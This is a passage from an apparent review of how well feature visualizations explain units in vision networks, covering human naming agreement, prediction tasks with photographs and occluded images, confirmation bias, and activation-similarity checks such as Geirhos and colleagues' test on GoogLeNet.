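When viewers describe an image in their own words, somebody has to decide which descriptions count as the same. "Puppy", "dog's face" and "brown fur" could be one answer, two or three. Broader categories raise the level of agreement. If people picked at random from 20 equally common names, two of them would agree 5% of the time. Sorting the names into four equal groups would raise that to 25% without changing any answers. Someone who knows the expected label may also stretch a category to include an answer that nearly fits.

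A program can do the comparison instead. It turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then computes the cosine similarity between the lists. This avoids case-by-case judgments, but "dog" and "cat" may come out as similar even though they are rival labels. The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Colin and colleagues report median similarities of .433 to .519 for their six networks. These scores let them compare the networks but don't show how much people agreed in absolute terms. A score of .50 would be poor if descriptions of unrelated features typically scored .40, but quite good if they typically scored .10.

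Researchers can get this baseline by shuffling the descriptions between units, as in the null comparisons described earlier. They should also count the viewers who saw nothing. If two of ten viewers say "dog" and eight can't name anything, agreement among those who gave a name is 100%.

People can give a feature the same label but have different ideas of what it represents. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used photographs to show people two sparse autoencoder features. Most people correctly named "branches" and "water". They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 2, how active each feature would be in other images. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged .63 for "water", with a standard deviation of .31 between people, and .51 for "branches", with a standard deviation of .15.

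Some of the images did not activate the feature at all. Only 7 of 16 people recognized all or almost all of these, and those 7 had written more detailed descriptions than the others. So "water" evidently meant something more specific to some viewers than to others.

### A naming experiment with AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether people see the same object in constructed images. For each unit of AlexNet, they used an image generator to make 100 images that strongly activated it, and arranged them in a 10-by-10 panel. They tested 3,299 panels:

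- 995 for units in the output layer, each of which stands for one ImageNet class
- 256 for the channels of the last convolutional layer
- 2,048 for units in the first fully connected layer, which comes between the other two

At least five people saw each panel. They said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it simply ("fish" rather than "goldfish"). Practice examples taught them to say no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

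If at least 80% of a panel's viewers said yes, the researchers judged whether the names matched one another. They also compared the names with the class of the photograph that activated the unit most and with the class that had the highest average activation.

| | Last convolutional layer | First fully connected layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
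| *Among those units:* | | | |
| Viewers' names matched one another | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Names matched the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Names matched the class with the highest average activation | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The output layer is a useful check on the procedure because researchers know which class each unit represents. When viewers consistently saw an object there, they nearly always named the right one. Yet about 41% of output units did not pass the 80% threshold, even though each has a definite class.

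Far fewer hidden units passed, about 11 in the convolutional layer and 63 in the fully connected one. That is still more than we would expect if "yes" answers fell on panels at random. If each of five viewers had a 21% chance of saying yes to a panel, at least four would say yes to about 0.8% of panels. So some hidden units did give more object-like images than others. We can't tell from these figures how many hidden units have a recognizable pattern, because the instructions excluded textures and shapes, and a viewer who correctly saw only fur in a panel had to answer no.

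For the hidden units that passed, viewers agreed with one another 80% to 90% of the time, but their label matched the class of the most activating photograph only 23% to 34% of the time. For example, all viewers of one convolutional channel's panel saw an object, and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated the channel most showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

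Neither class is an ideal standard. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a viewer who correctly named another object in it would count as wrong. The figure for the convolutional layer also rests on so few units that its standard error is 14 percentage points. The low match therefore doesn't prove that most of the labels were wrong, but it means that the viewers' agreement isn't proof that they were right.

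The agreement figures are somewhat generous. They cover only panels in which nearly everyone had already seen an object, and the categories were broad. Gale and colleagues counted "green peppers" and "apples" as the same answer for one unit. They also treated "beer", "glass" and "drink" as agreeing with one another and with both the "beer" and "wine glass" classes. The same generator made all the images, so any object it tended to add would have misled every viewer in the same way.

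AlexNet dates from 2012, and newer networks may give different results. We don't yet know how often people would name the same object if they saw only images constructed for a recent network. Among the newer studies, Colin and colleagues' experiment showed viewers photographs as well as constructed images, and Chiaburu and colleagues' survey used photographs. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of image priors did use constructed images, but it had only four human raters.

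### Seeing the same thing in noise

Viewers can agree because they share a bias. Many people will see a face in the same cloud, and asking more people doesn't make it more likely that the cloud contains one.

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed observers white noise, in which every pixel is random. In one experiment the observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S, and in another that they saw a smile on a face. According to *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, researchers in such experiments tell participants that half the images contain a hidden face or letter, although none do. Participants then have to compare each image with their own idea of what a face or an S looks like.

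Afterwards, the researchers work out how the noise was related to the answers. In the simplest version, they compute

`average of the "yes" images − average of the "no" images`

Gosselin and Schyns could recover the shapes that the observers had in mind because the observers had picked images in which random pixels happened to fall in roughly the right places. If the observers had guessed without looking, the result would have been more noise.

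Two people with similar ideas of a face should tend to see one in the same noise images, and kappa would count this as agreement beyond chance because it corrects only for the agreement that two unrelated sets of answers would produce. Suppose 100 units don't respond to faces, and the images for 30 of them happen to contain two dark spots side by side. If two raters both see a face in exactly those 30 images, they agree on every image and kappa is 1, but they are both wrong about those 30 units.

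Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias either. We can think of each rating as a sum:

`rating = effect of the unit + shared bias + individual error`

Adding raters reduces only the individual error. In the example of 100 raters, the tenth of the variation that the raters have in common could come entirely from their shared bias, and the reliability would still be .92.

People may also report what they think the researchers expect. Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, trained nine people on real faces under increasing amounts of noise, then showed them pure noise and told them that half the images contained a face. The participants reported faces in 23.5% of the images on average, with a range of 9.2% to 44.0%. When they reported a face, brain scans showed clear activity in face-processing regions for only four of the nine. The researchers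 suspect that the others had not really seen faces and were responding in the desired way.

The average is close to the 21% of "yes" answers for AlexNet's hidden units. The tasks were very different, and Gale and colleagues did not tell people that half the panels contained an object. But the noise experiment shows that people can give this many positive answers when there is nothing to find.

Individuals vary widely, so the choice of viewers also matters. *You Don't See What I See* found that people with certain personality traits tend to be less sensitive to what is in a noisy image and more likely to see something that isn't there. A study with two or three raters could easily include someone who often sees faces that aren't there. Researchers can measure this tendency by mixing null images into each viewer's set and counting that person's false alarms.

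### What agreement is worth

Low agreement is usually evidence against a label. If no two of the viewers' labels can both be true, and the most popular one gets 30% of the answers, then at most 30% of the viewers are right. However, the labels may be compatible, as "fur" and "dog" are for a channel that responds to furry animals. Viewers can also disagree about a polysemantic unit because half of them notice the cats and half notice the car bodies, in which case both groups are right about part of what the unit responds to. Researchers should therefore read the labels before they discard the image.

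High agreement is harder to interpret. If ten people all call channel 212's image a dog's face, the label may be right, but they would also agree if the face were an artifact of the method or if they all read the same thing into the image. The Chapmans' clinicians agreed because they shared an association.

How strongly agreement supports a label depends on how often viewers would agree on it if it were wrong. If viewers unanimously see a dog's face for 95% of channels that respond to dogs' faces, and for 10% of similar channels that don't, unanimity multiplies the odds in favour of the label by 9.5. If the second figure is 80%, it multiplies them by only about 1.2. Researchers can find out which figure applies by running a null comparison, but not by adding viewers for channel 212.

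## Do the images help people predict what a unit responds to?

Viewers can all agree on a label that is wrong, so since 2020 researchers have also asked them questions with a correct answer. For example, viewers see two photographs and say which one activates the unit more. A program can check the answer by comparing the two activations, so nobody has to judge whether a description is close enough, and viewers don't have to put what they see into words. If viewers learn something about the unit from the constructed images, they should answer correctly more often with those images than without them.

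Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023. They tested older networks, and most used the technique that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. The main recent study, from 2026, found a flaw in the most common task.

### Choosing between two photographs

The task comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activate it very little. They also saw two new photographs, one that strongly activates the channel and one that activates it very little, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly. In some trials the reference images were constructed, in others they were photographs, and in the rest there were none.

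Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with constructed images and 92% of the time with photographs, which were meant only as a simple baseline. With no reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they were right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with constructed images, and more often very confident.

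The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72% for constructed images and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was about 65% for constructed images and 73% for photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. People scored slightly higher on channels chosen for their legible images than on random ones, but the difference was not significant, and an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

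So people do learn something from the constructed images. But they can choose correctly even when they are wrong about what the unit responds to, because the two photographs come from opposite extremes and usually differ in almost every way. Suppose the hypothetical channel 212 responds to brown fur and a viewer thinks it responds to dogs' faces. Given a choice between a spaniel and a teapot, the viewer will still pick the spaniel, which is correct.

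The task also favours photographs as reference images. They are among the images that most activate the channel and come from the same collection as the correct answer, so they often share objects and backgrounds with it. A viewer can match a spaniel on a lawn to other dogs on lawns without knowing whether the channel responds to the fur, the face or the grass.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

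*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a task that can distinguish between such explanations. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If channel 212 responds to fur, covering a dog's furry flank may reduce the activation more than covering its nose, and someone who thinks the channel responds to dogs' faces would then choose the wrong copy.

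This should have suited constructed images, which supposedly isolate the cause of an activation from the things that merely accompany it. Fifty online participants in each condition answered 18 questions, and two of the researchers also did the task:

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine constructed images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
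| Five photographs and four constructed images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for the constructed images, but the difference is unimportant. Seeing these images raised people's accuracy by seven or eight percentage points compared with seeing no images, or roughly one more correct answer in 18. The other reference images helped about as much.

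People did better than chance without any reference images because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy whose square hides less of the main object gives 63% accuracy, and so does always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. People who saw the constructed images therefore scored only about four percentage points higher than a rule that uses no information about the unit.

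The mixed condition comes closest to testing what the constructed images add to photographs. Replacing four of the nine photographs with constructed images made no difference for the online participants. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether adding constructed images to all nine photographs would help.

People who saw the same kind of reference images also made rather different choices from one another. The average kappa between two participants was .14 with constructed images and .33 with photographs. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and so take more consistent information from them.

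Even someone who understood a unit perfectly might not score 100% on this task. A square of fixed size may cover several features or only part of one. In some questions, the two copies also had similar activations, and people tended to do worse on these.

### Nine networks and no gain from scale

If people do badly on a hard task, the images might still help with an easier one. *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2023) therefore looked for an upper bound on how much constructed images can help people understand a unit. It used a matching task with five sets of natural images and reached the conclusion given in its title. A low upper bound is stronger evidence than a low average on one difficult task, because it limits what any viewer could get from the images.

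*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reused the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each network and had 30 people answer questions about each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

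None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then nearly a decade old, although there were reasons to expect larger networks to be easier. A network with more units has less need to make features share them, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. With photographs, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network. Constructed images helped less than photographs for all nine, and with them people tended to do worse on networks that were better at classification.

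That last trend may reflect the images more than the networks. Researchers had developed most settings of the 2017 method on GoogLeNet. The study adjusted the number of steps and the reward for diverse images to each network, but not every other setting. However, photographs need no such settings, and they didn't become more helpful with scale either.

Constructed images helped people more with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one, as one would expect, since Engstrom and colleagues obtained clearer images from such networks. They helped significantly more with it than with any other network except GoogLeNet, but photographs were still far more helpful.

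The researchers then made the questions slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs in ImageNet with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell close to 50% with constructed images and also fell sharply with photographs. Units that had been easy to predict at the extremes did not necessarily stay easy. There was no obvious sign that the less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason, since the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. People had apparently learned to recognize little beyond a unit's most extreme inputs.

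### A better result for MACO

Fel and colleagues got more favourable results when they tested MACO, their method of constructing images with the frequencies of natural photographs. They used the task with covered photographs and divided 174 people into four groups. One group saw images made with the 2017 method, two saw MACO images (one with a mask that fades out unimportant areas, one without), and one saw no images. The units came from the networks VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT.

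Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group without images and the group with the older images. The results are differences in log-odds, where the log-odds of a correct answer are

`ln( p / (1 − p) )`

and p is the probability of being right. Unmasked MACO images raised the log-odds by 0.92 compared with no images, and masked ones by 0.69. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without images, this would mean about 79% and 75%.

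The older images did not improve accuracy significantly compared with no images. But their estimated effect was 0.26, which would raise the same person's accuracy from 60% to about 66%. The original occlusion experiment found a similar rise, so the two studies disagree less about the older method than they seem to.

MACO's advantage over the older method is fairly convincing because both groups answered the same questions. But the results are hard to compare with those of the earlier experiments.

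All the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a class such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". A viewer who recognizes broccoli in the constructed images only has to find the copy with more visible broccoli. Many hidden units have no such familiar name. Researchers also need less help with output units, because they already know which class each one stands for. A group that saw only the class name would have been a useful comparison. If its members had done equally well, people would have learned no more from the images than from the class name.

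Fel and colleagues also changed where the squares went. In a pilot with the original placement, people without any images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object, which made the answer harder to guess from the photograph and left more room for the images to help. Because of this change, the accuracy figures from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

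The result shows that better constructed images can help people, at least with output units. It doesn't show that they help more than photographs do, because no participants had photographs as reference images.

### A flaw in the two-photograph task

Colin and colleagues (2026) found that people can score above chance on the two-photograph task without knowing what a unit responds to. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 answers from 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 answers from 46 people), both significantly above chance.

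People could still see the weakly activating photographs, which let them work by elimination. In one example, these photographs showed that the unit was not a corn detector, so people could reject the new photograph of corn without any idea what the unit did respond to.

Borowski and colleagues' condition without reference images could not reveal this problem, because it also removed the weakly activating images. Their condition with a single strongly activating image avoids the problem. Accuracy with constructed images in that condition was about 65%, which is probably a better guide than 82% to what one constructed image conveys.

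The problem also affects comparisons between networks. With informative photographs, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline, the ranking reversed, with people scoring 23 points above baseline for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32.

However, subtraction is only one way to correct the scores. Suppose people recognize the feature in a share k of the questions, and otherwise are right as often as the baseline b. Then

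`accuracy = k + (1 − k)·b`, so `k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)`

For ResNet-50 this gives (0.83 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 57%, and for ViT-B/32 it gives (0.80 − 0.536) / 0.464, also about 57%. The correction removes ResNet-50's lead, but whether ViT-B/32 scores higher depends on how elimination and recognition combine.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no alternatives to choose from, so that people couldn't answer by elimination, and used them to compare six vision transformers. The units were sparse autoencoder features from a late layer. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and, for each photograph, selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed their checks.

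In both tasks, participants first studied the panel described earlier, with a constructed image (made by MACO), photographs and heatmaps. In the clicking task, they then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The researchers scored the click against a heatmap of that photograph, which they made with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes. The score is

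`s = 0.5 · p / m` if p is below m, and otherwise `s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)`

where p is the share of the heatmap's values that are no higher than the value at the click, and m is the same share for the heatmap's average value. If 70% of a heatmap lies below its average, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.85, and one at the 35th scores 0.25.

In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used the network CLIP to score how well each description matched small crops from the nine photographs, a measure they call plausibility. Scores ranged from about .13 to .35, and descriptions compared with the wrong feature's crops averaged .19. The researchers also measured how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were to each other.

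The table gives the results, with click scores multiplied by 100:

| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | .274 | .493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | .273 | .519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | .259 | .433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | .260 | .458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | .266 | .440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | .253 | .443 | 3.38 |

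ViT-S and ViT-B learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use and similar in size to ViT-B. All four scored lower than ViT-B on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Models that were better at classification or at outlining objects did not tend to score higher.

Networks whose features were active in smaller areas had higher click scores (a rank correlation of .91) and more plausible descriptions (.99). It is presumably easier to point to something confined to a dog's ear than to something spread across a whole scene. Click scores were much higher for DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, than for DINOv2. But six networks are too few to separate this property from others that may vary with it.

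The lower part of the ranking is less certain. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first, with 73.8. But SigLIP came last with 57.8, below DINOv2's 64.9, and ViT-S fell below CLIP and DINOv3. A click can therefore be scored as wrong partly because of an error in the heatmap.

A score of 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, corresponds to a click on a spot of average activity. The study didn't test people who saw no panel, and they might score much higher than 0.5 by clicking on the main object, especially because the features were chosen for their importance in classification.

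A plausible description can still be wrong. The crops come from the same nine photographs the participants saw, so if grass appears in most of the crops, "grass" will score well even if the feature responds to the animals standing on it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't directly measure whether a description captures the feature.

The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about feature visualization is that everyone saw the constructed image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. ViT-B's 86.0 might be entirely due to the photographs and heatmaps, or the constructed image might also have been important. A comparison with a second group who saw the same panel without the constructed image would have settled this.

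### Confidence and confirmation bias

DINOv2 was the network whose features people described most confidently but located least accurately. It also had the lowest agreement score and the second-lowest plausibility score. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, so DINOv2's lead is small. More importantly, confidence hardly varied between networks whose click scores differed by up to 15 points. Confidence was also only weakly correlated with plausibility (.34) and agreement (.30).

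Confidence can be informative. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with constructed images. But a researcher who feels sure of a label after looking at a single image can't make that comparison.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how readily people accept an explanation that supports a false claim. It tested heatmaps, a form of saliency map, and prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that a network compares with a new photograph. It did not test feature visualization. In each of its 19 studies, 50 people did one of two tasks.

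In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. For photographs of birds with GradCAM heatmaps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Knowing that a participant believed a prediction therefore raises the odds that it was correct by only about 8% (72.4 / 67.2 ≈ 1.08). With the three other methods, participants believed 53.6% to 62.8% of the wrong predictions about birds.

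Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of it may come from people assuming that a classifier is usually right, rather than from the explanations. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds, but this left nothing for a group without explanations to judge. The task therefore measures how often people believe wrong predictions when they see an explanation, but not how much the explanation adds to that belief.

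The distinction task makes it harder for participants to approve every prediction, because they see four for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and must pick the one they think is correct. With GradCAM heatmaps for bird photographs, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They identified the class the classifier had chosen in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. The heatmaps thus helped people somewhat in identifying the classifier's prediction, but hardly helped them recognize its mistakes.

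People also overestimated their understanding. Across all the studies, they rated it at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and 3.5 after seeing their score.

The agreement task is like showing someone the image for channel 212 and asking whether it looks like a dog's face. To reduce the temptation to say yes, researchers could instead ask which of four labels fits the image best. The labels would need to include plausible alternatives to "dog's face", such as "brown fur". If the other three were all kinds of furniture, viewers would pick "dog's face" whatever the channel responds to.

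### What a failed prediction can mean

If a viewer studies the image for channel 212 and then chooses the wrong photograph, the image may be misleading, the channel may respond to several unrelated things, or the viewer may have misread a good image. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which of these happened, but comparing results between conditions can narrow it down.

If people predict a unit's responses well from photographs but badly from constructed images, the problem is probably the constructed images. Both studies that used the two-photograph task found this pattern, although the photographs had the advantage of resembling the correct answers. In the occlusion experiment, people did equally badly with both kinds of image, which suggests some other problem.

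In that experiment, accuracy depended much more on the unit than on the reference images. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, which they could find in every kind of reference image. They did badly on another because no kind of reference image made clear what it responded to. Such a unit may be polysemantic or respond to something that people have no concept for.

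But calling a unit uninterpretable after testing one kind of image is risky. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, the units that people predicted well from photographs were not consistently the ones they predicted well from constructed images. Success with the two kinds of image was moderately correlated for a few networks, but there was no general trend. The researchers concede that a better explanation method might make the same units understandable.

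A lack of skill or effort explains little of viewers' errors. Experts did no better than other people in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, and the two researchers who took the occlusion test beat the online participants by only one to six points. But if a unit responds to a pattern too fine for people to see, experts will fail along with everyone else, even if the constructed image shows the pattern faithfully.

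The question may also be too hard. If covering one patch lowers the activation from 10 to 9.1 and covering another lowers it to 9.0, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the viewer misunderstood the unit. Researchers can check for this by including units whose role they know, such as an output unit for "peacock", and giving people photographs of peacocks as reference images. If viewers can't answer those questions either, researchers can't conclude much about the constructed images from viewers' failures on hidden units.

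## Does the network process the images as it processes photographs?

When viewers fail to predict a unit's responses from its feature visualization, the image may be misleading or the question may just be hard. Researchers can also check the image without viewers, by running it and some photographs through the network and comparing the activations in each layer.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed this check in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reason that feature visualization is meant to explain how a network processes natural images. A constructed image of a cat might excite the "cat" unit through the same intermediate features, such as paws, as photographs of cats do. If it excites the unit by a different route, it is a poor guide to how the network processes photographs. The paper's subtitle calls feature visualizations unreliable, meaning that they are untrustworthy, not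 that repeated readings disagree.

### How the check works

The check uses output units, whose classes are known, so researchers know which photographs should activate them. For a hidden unit, they would first have to decide what it responds to, which is what they want to learn from the visualization.

In each layer, Geirhos and colleagues measured how strongly the activations correlate for three kinds of pair:

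- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a feature visualization of the same class

They used Spearman's correlation, which ranks the activations for each image from lowest to highest and compares the ranks. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then rescaled the result:

`similarity = (c_vis − c_diff) / (c_same − c_diff)`

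where c_vis is the average correlation between photographs and visualizations, and c_same and c_diff are the averages for photographs of the same class and of different classes. A similarity of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does. A similarity of 0 means that it resembles it no more than a photograph of an airplane does. Here are some invented figures:

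| Layer | c_same | c_diff | c_vis | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Rescaling makes the layers comparable, but it can also magnify noise. In the early layer, raising c_vis by 0.01 would raise the similarity from 0 to 0.5, while in the late layer it would add less than 0.02. Geirhos and colleagues therefore left out the few layers where c_same and c_diff differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers.

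### The result for GoogLeNet

They tested GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1, with images made by the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. The similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the similarity was also low in layers that, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to object parts and complex concepts. Unsuitable settings are unlikely to explain the low similarity, because researchers developed the 2017 method largely on GoogLeNet.

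Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers randomly chose 10 of the 1,000 classes, made 10 visualizations for each, and compared only some of the pairs. Some of the ten classes may do much better or worse than the average.

Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the check is necessary for a trustworthy visualization, but not sufficient. They compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow.

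### Misleading or merely unusual?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from GoogLeNet's failure that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurements do not support so strong a claim, because the correlation includes every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the unit being visualized. Suppose a layer has 100 channels and only 5 of them affect the "cat" unit. A visualization could activate those 5 just as photographs of cats do and the other 95 differently. The similarity would be close to 0, but the image would still show what the "cat" unit uses.

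The layout of an image also affects the correlation. GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so two images with the same features in different places can have a low correlation. Constructed images often have parts of an object scattered across the whole picture. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

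The assumption that images of one class share a path has some support. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identified the connections that the vision transformer OpenCLIP uses to recognize certain classes. The connections for two breeds of corgi overlapped far more with each other than with those for revolvers. But repeated runs for the same class found somewhat different connections around a shared core, so a visualization may not have to follow a single path.

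Even if the network does process the image along a different path from photographs, the image may just be unusual. Bladon and Bent constructed a face that excited a simulated brain region far more than a photograph did, but they say the model does not necessarily represent it as a face in any everyday sense.

Realistic generated pictures can also produce different activations from photographs. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) used Stable Diffusion to generate counterparts to 793 photographs of scenes, each meant to contain the same objects as the original. They compared the activations of neurons they had matched to objects in the photographs. The photograph activated the neuron more strongly in 66% of cases when Stable Diffusion worked from a text description alone, and in 74% when it also started from the photograph.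 Some generated pictures may have left out an object, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a network can evidently respond differently to two pictures that people would describe the same way.

*CoSy* (2024) found only a small difference between synthetic and natural images of the same class, but it measured only the output unit's activation. Two images can excite that unit equally through different intermediate activations.

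A reviewer asked Geirhos and colleagues whether the visualizations failed simply because they were unlike the photographs the network had trained on. They recomputed the two baselines on two other collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of them. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to one another than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs.

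An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result. But both collections consist of photographs, and the researchers compared these photographs with one another, not with ImageNet's. A better control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If recognizable drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be weak evidence that an image misrepresents the unit.

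Zhou and colleagues use a different standard, calling an image unfaithful if it fails to activate the feature. They treat a departure from natural images as a problem for human understanding. By their standard, a strange image that strongly activates a unit is faithful to it. By Geirhos and colleagues' standard, the image must also activate the unit in the way photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues' standard is the relevant one for a claim such as "this unit detects dogs in photographs", and there is reason to doubt that GoogLeNet's visualizations meet it. The failed check doesn't show that any particular label is wrong.

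### Hidden units and newer methods

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* show hidden channels, which Geirhos and colleagues did not test, and their result may not apply to these images. A channel in an early layer may respond to something as simple as a curve, so fewer intermediate features could be wrong in its image. A channel two thirds of the way through GoogLeNet is more worrying, because the output units' images scored near 0 in all the layers before it. But that channel's own images are different and need a separate test.

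Researchers could adapt the check to hidden units by comparing a unit's visualization with the photographs that activate it most, and using random photographs for the lower baseline. This would work badly for polysemantic units. If a channel responds to both cats and car bodies, the photographs that activate it most will have little in common, and the two baselines may be too close together for the rescaled result to be informative.

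Görgün and colleagues made a simpler comparison for 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50. They measured how often a constructed image activated a neuron more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activate it most. The rate was about 31% for the older method, 26% for MACO and 56% for their own method, VITAL. Many images from the first two methods therefore did not activate the neuron as strongly as its top photographs do, so it hardly matters which path those images took through the network.

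The VITAL paper does not report Geirhos and colleagues' check, but it plots generated images and photographs of five dog breeds by their activations in ResNet50's second-to-last layer. The older method's images formed a single cluster away from the photographs of every breed, whereas VITAL's were among the photographs of the right breed. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two and can distort distances. VITAL also optimizes its images to imitate the activations of real photographs, which is close to what the check measures.

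*Feature Accentuation* (2024) did use a version of the check, and its method has a similar advantage. It starts from a photograph x₀ and searches for

`x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ]`

where a(x) is the unit's activation, h(x) lists the activations in a chosen earlier layer, and λ sets how closely they must stay to those of the photograph. Ordinary feature visualizations again had low correlations with photographs of their class. The new images had higher correlations with those photographs than the photographs had with one another, at least for moderate values of λ.

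This is an improvement in what the check measures, but the method penalizes the program for departing from a photograph's activations, so a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a method that did not optimize for it. A viewer could also misread the images. When the program exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it changed the picture considerably, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore shows the changes only in areas that matter to the unit in the original photograph.

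The paper also reports a test of whether the images help people choose which of two similar photographs activates a unit more. Accuracy was 50.3% without an explanation, 55.9% with top natural examples and 58.4% with the new images. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = .021), but each figure has a standard error of about five points. An image that scores very well on the check may therefore add little to what people can learn from photographs.

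No one appears to have published a replication of the check across a range of recent networks, or for sparse autoencoder features. A useful replication would weight each activation by how much it affects the unit. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which studies methods that mark the important parts of an input, makes a related distinction. Similar activations show that two internal states are close, but researchers need an intervention to show that the output depends on what those states share.

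### Two units with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a visualization can leave most of a unit's behaviour unknown even if the search finds the most activating image. The points where a function is largest and smallest don't determine its values in between.

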